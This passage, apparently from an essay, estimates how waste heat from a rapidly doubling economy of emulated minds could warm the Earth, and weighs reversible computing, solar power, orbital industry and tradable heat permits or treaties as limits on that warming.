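The comparison with Hanson's forecast assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, but in the past it has grown more slowly. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that since the first edition of the *Statistical Review*, about 75 years ago, world energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold. Energy use has therefore doubled about two thirds as often as output. At the same ratio, an em economy's energy use would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight after 13 or 14 months instead of nine.

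How much this helps depends on how long the boom lasts. By Hanson's count, earlier eras lasted between seven and ten doublings. Ten doublings of output, with energy use growing at the historical ratio, would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.2 degrees before feedbacks, which people could probably live with. If energy use grew as fast as output, ten doublings would warm it by about 10 degrees. A boom that lasted the full two years would be deadly in either case. To keep waste heat at 1% of sunlight after 24 doublings, ems would have to cut the energy used per unit of output by a factor of 280,000, whereas people cut it by a factor of a little over two in those 75 years.

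Energy use would probably follow output more closely in an em economy than it does today, for two reasons. Hanson bases his case for monthly doubling partly on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass, and twice as many factories need about twice as much power. He also expects em growth to depend more on adding inputs, and less on innovation, than growth does today. Someone who expects em output to be mostly designs and entertainment rather than physical goods can reasonably predict less heat, but must then explain the fast doubling some other way.

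### Computers that waste less

The best hope for more output with less heat is reversible computing. An ordinary chip constantly erases intermediate results, and each bit it erases must release a minimum amount of heat. In the 1970s Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer could instead undo its intermediate steps and return to its starting state. But as Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* explains, such a machine usually has to run infinitely slowly to give off no heat at all.

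A reversible computer that merely runs slowly still saves a lot of energy. Hannah Earley of Vaire Computing, which is developing reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's speed cuts its energy use to a quarter, so two such chips do the work of the original for half the energy. This is a company's account of its own technology, but the relationship is standard physics. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Earley calculated how heat depends on speed and found that a working reversible computer must always emit some heat.

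*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that waste heat is strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, because engineers can make each operation waste less heat by running it more slowly. But ems must also observe the world, act in it and talk to one another, and Hanson (1992), in *Reversible Agents*, asked whether machines that do these things must waste more energy than machines that only turn an input into an output. In his book he suggests that ems could later reverse their messages to each other as well as their private calculations. Nobody can mine copper reversibly, so an economy that keeps building things would save less energy.

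Economics limits the saving further. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, works out how fast an owner should run reversible processors. If each one costs p to rent and runs at speed s, and its energy and cooling cost q · s², then a unit of computing costs

p/s + q · s

This is lowest when p equals q · s², which means the owner spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. When chips get cheaper, owners run them more slowly and get more computing from every joule, but energy and cooling still take half the budget. If the price of energy and cooling stays the same, ems who spend twice as much on computing release twice as much heat. Reversible computing would reduce the heat released per thought, but not the total heat released for the same spending.

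The same formula implies that a high price for energy and cooling would reduce heat more than computing. If the price rose a hundredfold, ems with a fixed budget would run the same number of chips at a tenth of the speed, which would cut their computing by 90% and their heat by 99%.

### Sunlight, shades and orbit

Solar panels add less heat than reactors do, because the ground under them would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that each watt of power would add only 0.3 watts of heat if perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels replaced surfaces that reflect 30% of sunlight, the Earth's average. That would allow between one and two extra doublings of energy use.

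Real panels can do better or worse, depending on where they are. Suppose a panel absorbs 95% of the light that falls on it and turns 20% into electricity. On pale desert that used to absorb 65% of the light, it adds 1.5 watts of heat for every watt of electricity, while on dark sea it adds almost none. A nuclear station adds about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity.

There is also a limit to how much solar power can heat the Earth. The Earth reflects 29% of sunlight, and NASA attributes most of that to clouds, which panels on the ground can't darken. The surface reflects only about 7% of incoming sunlight, so if ems covered the entire planet with black panels, they would warm it by about 6 degrees before feedbacks. An economy that ran on sunlight alone would take people's fields before it made the planet too hot for them. Fusion would spare the fields, but it is the more dangerous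 source of heat because it has no such limit.

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman describes a similar limit. He thinks that machines harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be close to the most energy use the planet can sustain. That is more than a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 artificial minds for each human if each mind used as little power as a human brain. Before feedbacks, this might warm the Earth by 1.5 to 3 degrees if the power came from highly efficient solar panels, or by 5 to 10 degrees if it came from reactors. Shulman's limit is therefore too high for humans unless most of the power is solar.

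Ems could also block some sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* mentions reflective particles in the air and giant shades in space, and notes that dimmer light would also reduce solar power. It would harm crops too. Shades that blocked a tenth of the sunlight could cancel the heat from nine doublings of energy use, but after one more doubling they would have to block a fifth. If waste heat equalled the heat from sunlight, they would have to block all of it to keep the Earth's temperature the same.

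Moving industry into space avoids that trade-off, since heat from a computer in orbit doesn't pass through the atmosphere. Orbiting computers could send down drug designs and software without appreciable heat, but power beamed to the ground would warm the Earth as much as power from a reactor.

Launching the equipment also produces heat. A Falcon 9 rocket burns 300 to 400 megajoules of kerosene for each kilogram it puts in orbit. A satellite that generates 100 watts per kilogram has to run for five to seven weeks to produce that much energy, which is longer than Hanson's economy takes to double. Better launchers, or factories that used material from the Moon, would reduce this heat. But firms would have little reason to pay for either while they could release heat on Earth for free.

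### Whether ems would limit heat for themselves

The trillion ems in the earlier illustration, who together use 32 terawatts, would warm the whole Earth by only about 0.02 degrees, but the warming would become a problem if they kept multiplying.

People living near the ems' cities would notice the heat sooner. If each city took in cooling water at 10°C and returned it at 95°C, those trillion ems would together need about 90,000 cubic metres a second, more than twice the flow of the Congo. Near-boiling water in that quantity would kill most of the life in a fjord. The law can handle this kind of harm fairly well, because a fishing village knows who owns the pipe and can sue. But a farmer in India whose wheat fails in a heatwave can't trace the heat to any one city, and each city could truthfully say that the heatwave would have happened without its contribution.

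Ems do have some interest in a cool planet. Hanson argues that cooling need not limit the size of their cities, at least where there are large reservoirs of cool air or water. But the interest is weak because their hardware runs hot. If the intake water warmed from 10°C to 16°C, a city would need to pump about 8% more of it. With cooling at a quarter of an em's running costs, as in the earlier illustration, this would raise those costs by about 2%. An economy that doubles every month would hardly slow down to avoid that, even though the same 6 degrees of warming might reduce humans' wheat harvest by a third. At 48 degrees of warming, the city would need 2.3 times as much water, which ems would care about, but by then it would be too late to help humans.

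Even ems who wanted a cooler planet would have trouble getting one by acting separately. Suppose another terawatt of computing earns a firm $100 billion a year and does $300 billion of damage around the world. If the firm's owners hold 1% of everything the heat damages, they gain $100 billion and lose $3 billion, so they build it, even though the world loses $200 billion on net.

### What a heat quota or price would need

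The standard remedy is to make the firm pay for the damage, through a tax on heat or a required permit for each watt. Reversible hardware makes this more attractive, because a high price on heat would reduce heat much more than it reduced computing. Even a strict cap on waste heat, at 1% of absorbed sunlight, would allow 60 times today's energy use, enough for about 37 trillion ems at 32 watts each if nobody used energy for anything else.

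The charge should depend on the heat that a machine adds to the planet, not on the electricity it uses. Operators of solar panels on dark water would then pay almost nothing, reactor operators would pay the full rate, and firms that moved into orbit would stop paying. A tax that legislators revised once a year would be useless in an economy that doubled every month, because the price needed to hold heat steady would rise about 4,000-fold between revisions. With a fixed number of tradable permits, the price would adjust as firms bid against one another.

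Breaking a cap on heat would be harder to hide than secretly copying ems, because a violation large enough to affect the climate would involve far more than a thousand ems in a basement. A country that exceeded a 1% cap by a hundredth of the cap would release an extra 12 terawatts, more than half of what humanity uses now. NASA's CERES instruments already measure the Earth's outgoing radiation from orbit, and inspectors on the ground could look for power stations and heated rivers.

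Even if cheats can be identified, no world government exists to stop them. Shulman expects places that allow unlimited construction to attract it, as Dubai has attracted builders. He thinks that if the United States held back, the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by going ahead. If such a haven produced 1% of the permitted heat at first and doubled its output every month, it would use up the whole world's allowance in less than seven months. Other countries could threaten to stop buying its goods, but that would no longer deter the haven once it could make everything it needed.

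Wiblin suggested in the same interview that people who had just become ten or a hundred times richer might want more safety, and that better monitoring could help countries agree to slow down. Shulman replied, in part, that fixed election cycles during such a boom would be like having a single British government in power from 1800 until today. He recommends building the means of enforcement years in advance, at least for limits on computer hardware. The case is just as strong for a heat treaty, because if talks began with the boom and lasted a year, waste heat would reach two thirds of absorbed sunlight by the time they ended.

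Governments would also have to decide who gets the permits. If they divided a 1% cap equally among eight billion humans, each person would own the right to release 150 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, renting out that right would bring in about $130,000 a year. Ems would have to pay humans to heat the planet, and this income would grow with the economy. But permits that only biological humans could own would draw the sort of line that Grace warns about, and ems would gain a great deal by abolishing them. If governments issued some permits to ems, especially retired ones who live slowly enough to notice the climate changing, humans would lose part of that income but gain allies who would also be worse off if the cap failed.
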